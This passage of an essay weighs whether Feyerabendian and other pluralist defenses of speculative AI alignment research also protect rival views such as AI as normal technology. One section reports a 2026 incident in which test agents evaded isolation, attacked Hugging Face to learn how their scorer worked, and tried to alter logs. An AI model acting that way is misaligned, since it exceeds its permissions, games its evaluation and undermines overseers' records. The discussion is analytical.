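# Whether pluralist defenses of speculative AI risk research also protect its rivals and critics

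## The philosophical argument for many competing theories

Some researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI work on problems that no experiment can yet settle. They often defend this work by saying that the field is young, that nobody knows which approach will succeed, and that a young field should try many competing approaches before anyone demands results. This pluralist defense of speculative AI risk research raises a question of consistency. For example, a researcher in agent foundations might ask a funder for patience because the work is at an early stage and it would be a mistake to insist on evidence now. The next applicant thinks that AI is a normal technology, which will spread through the economy over decades and which governments can handle much as they handled electricity or the internet. If she asks for the same patience for the same reasons, does the first researcher have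 to support her request?

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealized agents, which are theoretical decision-makers with beliefs, goals and a rule for choosing actions. It is meant to prepare for aligning very capable AI, which means making such systems do what people intend. One typical problem is how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. Another is how an agent can reason about a world that includes the agent itself, since textbook decision theory places the agent outside the situation.

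This work is hard to test because its results are mostly definitions and theorems, and experiments can't refute a theorem. The theory could still fail to describe real machines, since its definitions may leave out something that turns out to matter in them. But it is meant for machines more capable than any that exist, so how well it fits current systems is only weak evidence for or against it. A skeptic will notice that this would also protect a useless theory from contrary evidence.

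Part of the normal technology view, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in 2025, is easier to check because anyone can measure how fast firms adopt AI. But its central forecast covers decades, so early figures cannot confirm or refute it either.

### Tenacity and proliferation

The best-known philosophical case for this kind of patience comes from Paul Feyerabend (1924–1994), an Austrian philosopher of science who taught at Berkeley for three decades. In *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), he was answering Thomas Kuhn, a historian who held that mature sciences advance through long periods of "normal science", in which everyone works within a single unquestioned framework, or paradigm.

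Under Feyerabend's principle of tenacity, scientists should pick, from the available theories, the one that promises the most fruitful results, and stick to it even when it faces considerable difficulties. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed keeping a theory until it becomes inconsistent with the data, but Feyerabend would keep it even then.

He gave several reasons. Theories can improve, and a later version may resolve the difficulties that defeated the first. Experiments also go wrong. When D. C. Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, an attempt to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, physicists took about twenty-five years to explain the disturbances in his results. H. A. Lorentz had given up trying to explain them, in despair, long before.

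Feyerabend's main reason was that scientists hardly ever compare a theory directly with the facts. They rely on what he called auxiliary sciences. To test Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves, an astronomer has to make assumptions about the atmosphere, how moving bodies behave, and how a telescope affects the image that reaches the eye. A correct theory of all this is unlikely to appear at the same time as a new cosmology. A clash between theory and observation may therefore show only that the theory does not yet fit with the rest of science.

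This part of Feyerabend's argument suits agent foundations best. The field's auxiliary sciences, such as the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, are immature, so a bad early result could easily mislead. The fit is imperfect because tenacity is advice for scientists whose predictions clash with observations, as the Copernicans' did. Agent foundations suffers more from having little evidence for or against it.

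If tenacity lets scientists keep a theory despite contrary facts, they need some other reason to replace it. Feyerabend argued that a rival theory can provide one. Suppose that a theory T has some difficulty. While T has no rival, its supporters can treat the difficulty as one more puzzle and, following tenacity, wait. Then somebody develops a rival, T′, which makes the difficulty stand out and promises to solve it. T is no longer the most promising theory available, and since tenacity requires scientists to choose the most promising one, they should now switch. So anyone who wants scientists to be able to replace their theories for good reasons must want alternatives before a crisis comes.

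Under the principle of proliferation, scientists should invent and elaborate theories inconsistent with the accepted view, even if that view is highly confirmed. Chang (2024) quotes this later wording of the principle in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*.

Proliferation also depends on tenacity. A new theory is usually at a disadvantage against the one it challenges, because the auxiliary sciences developed around the older theory. Without tenacity, researchers would drop the new theory at its first contrary result, and proliferation would produce ideas that nobody kept long enough to develop. Feyerabend attributed the growth of knowledge to "the active interplay of various tenaciously held views". A researcher who claims tenacity for his own program while resisting proliferation accepts only half of this argument, and he has no good way of finding out that he should abandon it.

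Kuhn's answer was that close work within one paradigm brings its failures to light, and that schools which argue endlessly about fundamentals waste their energy. Chang thinks Kuhn and Feyerabend agreed more than Feyerabend admitted. Each school can be single-minded in its own work while the field contains several such schools, so the field gets the benefits of concentration without a monopoly. If that is right, pluralism obliges agent foundations researchers to tolerate the existence of other people's theories, but not to spend their time on them.

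### Evidence that a rival brings to light

Feyerabend also made a stronger claim, that some evidence against a theory cannot be found until somebody develops an alternative. His standard example was Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. Nineteenth-century thermodynamics described heat without any theory of molecules, and its second law ruled out a process that draws heat from surroundings at a single temperature and turns all of it into work. The jitter looks like a small violation of that law. But a physicist who had only thermodynamics could not show this, because it would have required following a particle's exact path and measuring the minute quantities of heat that passed between it and the liquid, which no instrument could do.

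The kinetic theory, on which heat is the motion of molecules, offered a way around the obstacle. In 1905 Albert Einstein used it to predict that the average of a wandering particle's squared displacement grows in proportion to the time elapsed. Experimenters' measurements agreed with him a few years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Feyerabend* describes the refutation as indirect. Physicists gave up the old theory because a theory incompatible with it had predicted the jitter correctly, not because anyone had deduced a prediction from the old theory and shown it to be false.

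In *Feyerabend's humanitarian pluralism and its relevance for science-based policy*, Bschir (2024) reports that Feyerabend concluded that scientists need a whole set of theories for a test, rather than a single theory to compare with the world. The theories in this set partly overlap, contradict one another and are all "factually adequate".

Chang allows that historians could dispute the details of the Brownian case, but he finds the general point plausible. However, the point is narrower than a call for many approaches. The kinetic theory helped because it supplied a quantity that experimenters could check, and an alternative that predicts nothing cannot uncover hidden evidence in this way. The argument also requires theories to be "factually adequate", which would exclude many fringe claims.

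The argument is also harder to apply to AI because people disagree about which theory is the accepted one. Among those who work on catastrophic risk, the normal technology view is unorthodox, while elsewhere in computer science agent foundations is more likely to be. Each side can therefore cite proliferation against the other.

Feyerabend's requirements for alternative theories loosened over the years, so anyone who uses his work to defend agent foundations has to choose between the early and later versions. In his 1962 essay "Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism", Feyerabend required theories to be testable and wanted scientists to abandon them as soon as they failed a test. In letters to Kuhn from about the same time, which Chang examines, he ruled out ad hoc hypotheses and any move that makes a theory harder to test. Tsou, in *Feyerabend’s Realism and Expansion of Pluralism in the 1970s*,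 dates the change to the middle of the 1960s, after which Feyerabend treated even myths and religious theories as full alternatives to science. The early version offers little support for agent foundations, while the later version strongly supports it but supports almost everyone else equally.

### Mill, and what "anything goes" meant

Feyerabend traced the idea that knowledge grows through competition between alternative views to the earliest Greek philosophers, and he credited John Stuart Mill with developing it into a general philosophy in *On Liberty* (1859).

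Mill argues against silencing opinions by considering three cases. If the silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct an error, and whoever silences it assumes he cannot be wrong. If it is partly true, it may supply what the received opinion leaves out. Even if it is wholly false, it is useful as a challenge to the received opinion, because people who never have to defend a truth come to hold it as a prejudice and forget what it means.

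Mill's argument does not depend on the merit of the opinion, so it also covers rivals and fringe claims, but the protection it gives them is modest. Mill was attacking censorship and the social pressure of majorities. He did not hold that anybody must fund an opinion, and he thought people could act on their own best judgment as long as others stayed free to contest it. He also thought an opinion loses protection when expressing it incites harmful action. In his example, a newspaper may print that corn dealers starve the poor, but the law may punish someone who says it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

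Mill first appears in Feyerabend's published work in 1970, according to Tsou, and helped turn an argument about science into one about society. The social argument is looser than the scientific one. Bschir finds that Feyerabend often called science confined to a single framework inhumane but never systematically explained why. The pluralist defense of AI risk research is about what a young field needs, so it has to rest on the narrower argument about scientific knowledge.

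The slogan "anything goes" dates from the same period. *Consolations for the Specialist* uses it as a charge against Feyerabend's friend, the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who wanted to judge whole research programs by whether they progress or degenerate over the long run. Feyerabend asked how long that was, since a program that looks degenerate may be about to recover. If its supporters may wait, "why not wait a little longer?" Lakatos's standard never forbids anything unless it has a time limit, and any limit is open to the objection that it came too soon. Feyerabend concluded that the method was an ornament and that Lakatos had adopted "anything goes" without noticing.

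Feyerabend's later statements are harder to reconcile. The summary of his *Against Method* (1975) states flatly that the only principle that does not inhibit progress is "anything goes", which reads like a rule of his own. But Hacking reports in *Introduction to the Fourth Edition* that Feyerabend, in the preface to the Chinese edition, called it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the second statement, arguing that anyone who insists on one general method that never blocks progress will end up with a rule too empty to use. A remark quoted by Lloyd (1996) also supports it, since Feyerabend there compares the anarchist to an undercover agent who plays the game of Reason in order to undercut it. On this reading, "anything goes" is the conclusion a rationalist reaches from rationalist premises. Hacking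 adds that Feyerabend did think many ways of working succeed, including the very different methods of the different sciences.

The slogan therefore gives a defender of agent foundations little support, because it follows only from somebody else's premises and so does not grant permission. The objection about time limits, from which the slogan arose, is also awkward for anyone who asks a funder to be patient without saying for how long.

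### Pursuit, acceptance and four kinds of protection

"Patience" with a scientific tradition can mean several things. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a tradition, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. An early nineteenth-century chemist could sensibly work on atoms before thinking the case for them was good.

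Laudan answered the two questions differently. Scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most, and the most important, problems so far, after subtracting for its failures. They may pursue a tradition that has lately been solving problems faster than its competitors, even if its overall record is still weak. If they could work only on the leading tradition, no new one could catch up. Laudan's rule for pursuit is much less strict than a demand for proof, but it still requires a record of recent progress. Defenders of agent foundations could appeal to it only by saying which problems the field has solved recently and how anyone can tell that they are solved.

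Protecting a theory here means exempting it from a demand for evidence. The exemption may apply to pursuing the theory, funding work on it, believing it or letting it influence policy, and the arguments above support these to very different degrees.

The case for pursuit is the strongest, because letting someone work on an idea takes little from other people. Feyerabend saw no need to suppress "even the most outlandish product of the human brain". Funding is harder to justify, because giving money to one applicant leaves less for others. Feyerabend thought that most scientists go on solving ordinary puzzles while a small minority develops competing theories, and that the minority matters for its function, not its size. This supports funding some agent foundations work but does not settle how much. Chang leaves the division of resources to ordinary democratic bargaining among competing interests.

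None of these arguments justifies believing a theory. A researcher may be right to spend years on a theory that she thinks has a one in twenty chance of being true, but those years of work are no reason for anyone to think it more likely.

Policy influence differs from the rest because other people bear the consequences. Feyerabend's view of this changed. In 1970, according to a letter to Lakatos that Hacking found, he considered writing in his preface that he favored anarchism in thinking and in private life but not in public life. By 1978 he wanted a society in which all traditions have "equal access to the centers of power". Bschir and Simon Lohse have since applied his pluralism to the scientific advice that governments took during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the step from research to policy has advocates. But that step needs premises about public decisions that the Brownian motion example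 does not provide.

### The symmetry test

The symmetry test checks whether an argument's premises, unchanged, still support protection when applied to a view that the person using the argument rejects. Here is how it applies to the two applicants.

1. The field is young, nobody knows which approach will succeed, and competing approaches expose one another's errors.
2. In such a field, an approach deserves protection of a stated kind (pursuit, say) even if it has no early results.
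3. Agent foundations is an approach in this field, so it deserves that protection.
4. The normal technology view is also an approach in this field.
5. So the normal technology view deserves the same protection.

A researcher who dislikes the conclusion can avoid it either by naming a relevant difference between the views or by giving up a premise.

A difference is relevant only if it bears on the reasons in steps 1 and 2 and he accepts its consequences for his own work. He can't object that the normal technology view is mistaken, because the argument began by saying that nobody knows. If that view already has plenty of money, that bears on whether to fund it but not on whether to pursue it. He might say that only "serious" approaches count, but then he has to define "serious" in a way that includes agent foundations. Or he might point out that the normal technology view makes claims about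 the spread of AI that people can check today. That difference is real, but it suggests that the normal technology view needs less exemption from evidence than his own does, which doesn't help his case.

Giving up a premise is simpler but does more damage to his position. He may decide that the field is no longer so young, or that an approach without results deserves nothing after all. Either change blocks step 5, but it also blocks step 3.

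Researchers who invoke pluralism must also support the same kind of protection for their rivals as for themselves. They can easily claim funding for their own work while granting rivals only a right to exist, and describe both as pluralism.

Passing the test does not show who is right about AI. A funder who refuses both applicants until they produce results passes, and so does one who funds both. The test also applies in reverse. A supporter of the normal technology view who demands early results from agent foundations has to say what early results support a forecast about the coming decades.

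Step 4 needs some care when applied to other views. Proponents of AI ethics framings, which start from present harms, power and justice, often already have evidence and ask for priority, so they may not be asking pluralists for patience. For a fringe claim, which nearly all researchers in the relevant fields consider not worth pursuing, the dispute will be over whether it counts as an approach. Anyone who excludes it needs a reason other than its unpopularity, because agent foundations has been unpopular too.

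### Rivals and critics

The second applicant is a rival, someone with a different account of AI and its risks. A critic says that speculative AI risk research should meet a higher standard or receive less support. One person can be both, such as an economist who expects AI to spread slowly and advises the funder to stop funding agent foundations research until it produces results.

Proliferation is a principle about theories, so it applies directly to a rival who proposes one. A critic may object without offering an alternative theory, which is a weakness in Feyerabend's scheme because contrary facts alone cannot dislodge a theory whose supporters hold on to it. But the critic's demand for evidence is itself a method, so pluralists have to be clear about whether their pluralism covers methods as well as theories.

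If the pluralist wants many theories and one common standard for judging them, he can argue with the critic about whether her demand meets that standard, as Feyerabend could have done in the early 1960s. If he also wants many methods, the critic can ask him to include hers. If he refuses, he is ranking methods and owes her reasons for the ranking, but if he agrees, he seems to have protected a rule that would close his own program.

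Chang faces a similar puzzle when he asks what a pluralist should think of communities that allow only one way of working. He sees no easy argument in Feyerabend's pluralism for forbidding them. Chang's "tolerant pluralism" lets such communities continue as long as they cannot suppress others. On those terms, the critic may hold her own laboratory to strict standards of evidence, publish against agent foundations, and believe none of it. But she may not have a veto over everyone else's work, and agent foundations researchers on a grant panel may not have one over hers.

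Chang hopes to go beyond this to what he calls interactive pluralism, in which people may think their own approach superior but must still regard the others as worth engaging with. By that standard, researchers who leave the critic alone but never answer her fall short.

Limited money makes the terms harder to apply. "Pay for this only when there are results" is an opinion, and Mill would protect it. But if the field's only funder follows that advice, a research program closes. A pluralist who wants to protect the opinion and prevent the closure can reasonably ask for more than one funder, but until a second one exists, the pluralist has to say which matters more.

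## How pluralism is used to defend speculative alignment research

The fullest pluralist defense of speculative AI risk research is a series of online essays by Adam Shimi about how alignment research produces knowledge. Shimi came to alignment from theoretical computer science and later worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company. His main essay, on solving problems before they appear, opens with a thought experiment about someone who has to cure a disease that nobody has caught yet. She has no patients to examine and no way to test a drug, so it may seem that she can do nothing.

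Shimi thinks alignment researchers are in a similar position. He describes science as making claims about the world and then checking whether they are true. Engineers try their best solution, see how it fails, and try again. Neither method works in the usual way on a machine that nobody has built. Experiments on current systems can still help, but researchers have to argue separately that the results will carry over to later ones.

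He claims that scientific methods lose the guarantees here that let people in other fields use them without much thought. He does not think science is useless here, and he rewrote an earlier draft that suggested it was. The argument follows, with premise 6 added from a later essay.

1. The AI systems that alignment research is about do not exist yet.
2. So nobody can test a theory of those systems by experiment or improve a solution by trial and error, and there may be only one chance to get it right.
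3. The methods of science and engineering therefore have no privilege over other ways of producing knowledge about alignment.
4. Where no method is privileged, researchers should use every method they can, and should say openly how each one is supposed to produce knowledge.
5. Agent foundations and other conceptual work use such methods.
6. The problem is real, and researchers have to solve it, not just study related problems.

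It follows that critics should not dismiss conceptual work merely because it has no experiments. This defends pursuing the work, but Shimi doesn't say how much money it should get or ask anyone to believe its conclusions without examining them. Premise 6 explains why the work is urgent, since a skeptic who accepted only the first five could suggest waiting until the systems exist and ordinary methods work again.

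The step from premise 3 to premise 4 needs support, because the failure of the best methods does not make the others better. Shimi supports it by comparing arguments about AI with results in theoretical computer science, a field that is good at extracting knowledge from unlikely places. One of these arguments is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. Under this thesis, some subgoals, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, are useful for so many purposes that AI systems with very different goals would tend to adopt them.

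Alex Turner and colleagues studied a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. Because nobody can list all possible goals, they took an arbitrary goal and considered every variant produced by shuffling its rewards among the states. If the environment has certain symmetries, the best strategy for most of these variants involves seeking power.

Shimi compares this with the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear optimization problems that takes exponentially long in the worst case but is fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained why by adding a little random noise to the inputs. The slow inputs are so isolated that this noise turns them into easy ones. Goals that don't reward power-seeking are isolated in a similar way, but they are the ones a designer wants to hit.

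A critic can also use the comparison to find weaknesses. Turner's theorems don't describe how developers choose goals. Developers may aim at the safe goals, or choose from a small region where safe goals are common. So Shimi's defense exempts conceptual work from a demand for experiments but leaves it open to criticism.

His other main example is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's competence does not determine its goals. Shimi compares it to the "barriers" in complexity theory, which are proofs that certain techniques cannot by themselves settle a famous open question. The thesis rules out one argument for optimism, that a competent system would work out what people really meant and therefore do it, but does not show that AI will be dangerous.

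These examples show that an argument can be precise and open to refutation without experiments, although that doesn't establish that it describes real machines. They also show that premise 4 requires a method to come with an account of how it produces knowledge. The normal technology view appears to meet this requirement, because Narayanan and Kapoor reason from the history of earlier technologies, and historians know a good deal about how such analogies go wrong.

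### Four levels of pluralism

Premise 4 recommends variety but doesn't specify what should vary. In a later essay on when a field should back a single paradigm, Shimi distinguishes four levels at which research can vary. He pictures a problem as a space with many dimensions, where evidence is either scattered or clustered in veins, like ore. In this picture, the value of variety depends on how the evidence is distributed.

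| Level | What varies | Historical example | When variety helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Methods and analogies within one person's work or one tradition | Archaeologists reconstructing a Maya human sacrifice from burned remains, isotopes, colonial texts and architecture | The available evidence is thin and scattered |
| Approach | Attempts at the same version of the problem | Electrolysis | There are several veins, or much scattered evidence |
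| Operationalization | Ways of making the problem concrete | Nineteenth-century chemists identifying atoms by weight, by volume or by what could replace them in a compound | Several versions each bring some evidence to light |
| Problem | The problem itself | Shimi could not find one | Evidence about another problem bears on the original one |

The archaeological example comes from the philosopher Adrian Currie, and the two from chemistry are from Chang's *Is Water H2O?* (2012). Shimi also gives cases in which a field did well without much variety, so he is not claiming that more approaches are always better. Linguists, for example, reconstructed features of Proto-Indo-European, the ancestor of most European languages, with a single method and set of assumptions. Using Shimi's model requires knowing where the evidence lies, which researchers in a young field don't know. Shimi calls his answer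 tentative and says that someone still has to turn the model into criteria that researchers can apply to alignment.

Chang's main case for variety among approaches is electrolysis. When chemists first passed an electric current through water, oxygen appeared at one wire and hydrogen at the other. They assumed that the current was breaking water molecules apart. If so, the two gases should have come from the same place, yet they appeared at wires that could be inches apart. Chang calls this the distance problem.

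Johann Ritter denied that the water was breaking apart. He thought positive electricity combined with water to make oxygen and negative electricity combined with it to make hydrogen, so each gas appeared where its kind of electricity entered. On this view, water was an element. Chemists who thought it was a compound had three other explanations for why the gases appeared at separate wires. One was that the current removed one ingredient from the water around each wire and left too much of the other. Another was that electricity carried one ingredient invisibly across the gap. Theodor Grotthuss proposed the third, that the water molecules formed a chain between the wires. When one wire took a hydrogen particle from the nearest molecule, the oxygen left behind combined with a hydrogen particle from the next molecule, and so on down the chain, so gas escaped only at the ends.

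None of these explanations was good enough to displace the others, and chemists went on working with several systems for most of the century. Svante Arrhenius then built his theory of ions from parts of three of them. Jöns Jacob Berzelius had supplied the idea of charged ions, Michael Faraday had weakened the influence of older ideas about electrical attraction, and Rudolf Clausius had suggested that molecules break apart spontaneously. Chang argues that Arrhenius could not have reached his theory by the same path if any one system had held a monopoly.

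This is good evidence for keeping several explanations under consideration when none is clearly best. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, because the chemists could reproduce the phenomenon in the laboratory whenever they liked. They had plenty of data and disagreed about what it meant, whereas Shimi's alignment researchers don't have the phenomenon available to study.

### Where the pluralism stops

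Shimi expects that it is usually a mistake for researchers to work on different problems, because those who are free to choose will drift toward the easier ones. This does little harm in a field whose only goal is to learn more about the world, but alignment, he writes, is a field "where you actually have to solve the problem". He allows that working on other problems might sometimes help.

This argument is sound as advice to people who agree about the problem. Someone who believes that advanced AI could escape human control, but publishes on whatever is easiest to measure in current systems, may be wasting her time by her own standards. The argument doesn't apply to someone who thinks the problem is misdescribed. A proponent of the normal technology view denies that humanity faces a single technical problem that it must solve in advance or perish. She therefore hasn't drifted from a hard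 problem to an easy one, and telling her that researchers "have to solve" it assumes what she disputes. Shimi argues for the limit only as it applies to his colleagues, and assumes that it also applies to people who deny the problem.

All fields take some problem for granted, and cancer research doesn't reserve jobs for people who deny that cancer exists. But cancer researchers can point to patients, while under premise 1 alignment researchers have nothing comparable, so their confidence in premise 6 must come from arguments such as the one about convergent subgoals. A rival can answer with an argument from the history of technology, and premise 3 gives neither argument priority.

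Shimi's first essay is more open on this point than the later one. In it, Shimi invites critics to argue that developers choose goals from the safe part of the range. A successful argument would shrink the problem that the later essay treats as fixed.

The electrolysis case is also a reason not to define the research problem too rigidly. Shimi acknowledges that the chemists' question was ill-posed, because the current reacts with ions in the water and does not split the molecules. Ritter had rejected the assumption that produced the distance problem. He was wrong to think that water is an element, but Chang describes the suppression of his view as the one major exception to the tolerance that served electrochemistry well. The example suggests that people who reject the question should also be given some tolerance.

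Whether Shimi's pluralism includes the normal technology view depends on how that view is classified. In an earlier discussion, Shimi divided alignment into a picture of what future AI systems will be like, an account of what it would mean for them to behave well, and the work of getting them to do so. He thought it too early to settle the first two and wanted researchers to develop several versions of each. The normal technology view is partly a picture of what future AI systems will be like. Described that way, it belongs at the level of operationalization, one of the two levels where Shimi expects variety to do the most good. But his pluralism excludes the view if it is described as a denial of the problem, and he offers no rule for choosing between these descriptions. AI ethics framings are less likely to be included this way, because they begin with a different problem.

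### Whether the defenders cite Feyerabend

None of the defenders discussed here bases their case on Feyerabend. Shimi relies on Chang and Currie. He names Feyerabend in another essay, but mainly to complain about him. He credits Feyerabend with accurate and crucial criticisms of scientific method, then groups him with Kuhn and Karl Popper as philosophers who wanted a few simple rules for every science. Shimi thinks a method may work in one field and fail in another. Physicists, for example, can often correctly guess that an unknown function is simple, but the same guess would fail in much of machine learning.

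Feyerabend does have readers in the same circles. *Book Review Against Method*, a sympathetic 2025 review on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate takes place, agrees with him that no universal recipe guarantees scientific progress, but does not apply the idea to alignment. Feyerabend's closest connection to Shimi is through Chang. In *Agent-Based Modeling as a Philosophical Method*, Dunja Šešelja (2026) lists Feyerabend and Chang's 2012 book together as pluralist defenses of diversity in science.

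A critic therefore has to apply the symmetry test to Shimi's own premises, since the fact that Feyerabend also protected myths doesn't count against Shimi. Shimi thinks the right method depends on the circumstances, so he can recommend pluralism for alignment without recommending it for medicine. But forecasts of how society will cope with future AI also concern systems that don't exist yet, so proponents of the normal technology view can say they work in the same circumstances.

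### The case that practitioners make

People who work on agent foundations usually defend it by explaining what it is for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the obstacles to a mathematical account of good reasoning for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Traditional models assume that the agent can describe its environment in full detail and knows how the environment responds to each action. But a real machine's model of the world has to fit inside that world, and the machine has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or work against one another.

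John Wentworth explains in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) why anyone concerned with safety should want such an account. He starts with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good proxy for something once people optimize for the measure. He tells a story about a Soviet factory that makes tiny, useless nails when planners reward it for the number of nails, and heavy lumps when they reward it for weight. A powerful AI system trained on human ratings may likewise learn to produce whatever looks good to the raters.

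Wentworth's proposed remedy is to find what he calls the True Name of a concept, a mathematical definition that holds up however hard anyone optimizes against it. His example is an engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking secrets through stray radio signals. Suppose she makes sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. Correlation picks up only linear relationships, so this isn't enough. If the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the leaked signal is Y = X², their correlation is zero, but an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows that X = 0. The engineer should have used mutual information:

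I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

This is zero only when X and Y are independent, in which case no eavesdropper can learn anything about the internal signal from the leaked one.

Wentworth hopes for definitions this good for goals, optimization and perhaps human values, though he leaves open whether human values have a True Name. The radio example shows that such definitions are possible for some concepts, but it gives little reason to expect one for human values.

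Wentworth's argument is also hard to reconcile with pluralism. He is explaining why some researchers think alignment can't make substantial progress until someone answers these foundational questions. If they are right, the other approaches depend on agent foundations, which therefore deserves more than an equal place among them. That is a stronger claim than "nobody knows which approach will succeed", and a funder could reasonably ask for evidence of it.

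Practitioners also disagree about experiments. Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to prove, both mathematically and empirically, that systems fitting the definition have the other properties people expect of the concept. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, finds it hard to think how experiments would be relevant to his work. He writes that powerful agents do not exist and that building one to study would be fatally dangerous. He also thinks that existing models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. These are versions of premises 1 and 2, but he adds a claim that Shimi does not make, that researchers already have enough information about agents and only need to understand it. He compares this to Alan Turing's work on the theory of computation in 1936, which, as far as Altair can tell, never needed an experiment to get past a difficulty.

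An anonymous reader replied to Altair that researchers can test their theories on humans, who are agents, and on current AI models, which are partly agents. The reader asked why anyone should trust a theory of agency when the first powerful systems arrive if it doesn't apply to either. The reader also suspected that computation is a lucky case, since every attempt to give many other intuitive concepts a neat formal definition has failed. Another reader, aysja, answered that thought experiments and mathematics have produced many of the most important concepts in science, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, and that most experiments lead nowhere too. The first reader responded that scientists later checked those ideas against the world, and that a researcher who can't think of a relevant experiment can't find out if his theory is wrong.

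Aysja's examples support pursuing speculative alignment research because they show that this kind of work sometimes produces extremely valuable results. They don't resolve the last point, about how the field would stop pursuing a mistake.

Altair's pluralism extends to other people's work. He is glad that some AI safety researchers run experiments on existing models, and writes that "AI safety needs a million different people doing a million different jobs." In *What's next for the field of agent foundations*, a 2023 dialogue whose participants included Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, one participant similarly wants many people with different expertise to think about agency, so that a small fraction of them might discover something fundamental. Altair and this participant both welcome variety among people who already accept the problem.

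A commenter on *What's next for the field of agent foundations* goes further and thinks it is "a real mistake" to hold all work to the same standards of feedback and clear practical benefit, because many great scientists wouldn't have met them. The commenter would welcome such standards once the field has more of a foundation, but doesn't say how to tell when it does. This reasoning isn't specific to agent foundations, so it protects the pursuit of any immature theory, including a rival's.

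### Kwa's demand for results

Many alignment researchers describe their field as "preparadigmatic", meaning that it has not yet reached the stage in Kuhn's account where everyone shares a framework. Wentworth has argued that researchers in such a field need to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, or basic ways of looking at the problem, so that a paradigm can eventually form. Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, thinks that this gets Kuhn wrong. He reads Kuhn as saying that a paradigm is an approach that has proved itself by solving problems that people with other approaches already considered important, rather than an average of frames that researchers agree on through discussion.

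Kwa advises researchers to find out which problems the other camps care about and then use their own frame to solve some of them. He names five researchers to represent five camps, from Nate Soares of MIRI to David Bau, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. He acknowledges that people need time to develop a frame first.

So Kwa accepts many approaches, and his objection is about how they earn wider acceptance. This fits Laudan's distinction between pursuit and acceptance. Agent foundations researchers may pursue their frame for now, but others need not adopt it until it has solved a problem they wanted solved. Kwa's test can also be applied before the dangerous systems exist, since a theory of agency could prove useful to someone who studies present-day networks. That weakens the inference from premise 2 that the research need not show early results.

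The test would be fair to rivals if they could take part. A proponent of the normal technology view might, for example, predict how firms will deploy AI agents more accurately than alignment researchers can. But all of Kwa's camps work on making AI safe, so the people who decide which problems matter already accept something like premise 6. A related complaint on LessWrong is that alignment resembles the Apollo program more than physics, because its researchers agree on the goal and are confused only about how to reach it, though this describes only the people who accept that goal.

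By Kwa's standard, agent foundations has not done well. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a 2026 draft, says that none of the field's progress makes its goal feel any closer. But it adds that nobody has shown the goal to be unreachable. It proposes that researchers try to prove that it is, because they would either succeed or discover unexplored directions. This would give researchers a way to learn that they should stop, which Altair's critic said was missing.

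### The first premise after the Hugging Face incident

Shimi and Altair both wrote before July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although they recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

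The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their account may therefore be wrong in places, but the attack is not in doubt. Speaking for herself, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot.

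Premise 1 is still true of the systems that alignment researchers fear most. But some agents now show behavior those researchers predicted, so several speculative questions have become testable. Researchers can measure how often agents adopt subgoals that nobody assigned, such as gaining access to a computer or hiding evidence, and which kinds of training make this more common. They can also study Goodhart's law in agents that pursue a score at the expense of the task. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior or it appeared suddenly. METR's other questions are whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether the developer's planned fixes will address the cause.

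The incident does not confirm Turner's theorems, which concern the best possible strategies across a huge range of goals. These agents were imperfect and came from a particular training process. But anyone who predicts that trained agents will seek power can now look for evidence, and can no longer cite premise 1 as a reason for having none.

The transcripts still can't show how an agent ought to reason about a world that contains it, which is the subject of *Embedded Agency*, or whether human values have a True Name. They also can't show whether a fix that works on these agents would work on much more capable ones. Some researchers expect success with weaker systems to carry over, while others think they would learn almost nothing from it. This case also doesn't settle the second half of premise 2, that there may be only one chance, because people survived the failure, investigated it and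 began planning countermeasures, as in normal trial and error.

Altair could reply that the agents in the incident were not powerful in his sense. That may be right, but it makes his version of premise 1 very hard to overturn with new data. If an agent counts as powerful only when it is too dangerous to experiment on, no safe experiment will ever supply the missing data, and the request for patience is indefinite.

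Proponents of the normal technology view also need to explain the incident. They can describe it as a failure of security and test design, which better controls will fix. To meet the standard they apply to agent foundations, they would have to say in advance what sort of incident would count against their view once those controls are in place.

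## The view that protection extends to every rival

Some researchers think the pluralist defense protects everyone who studies AI under the same conditions, including people who consider agent foundations a waste of money. Whether it does depends on what the rivals claim, because its premises may apply to some of them better than others.

### The normal technology thesis

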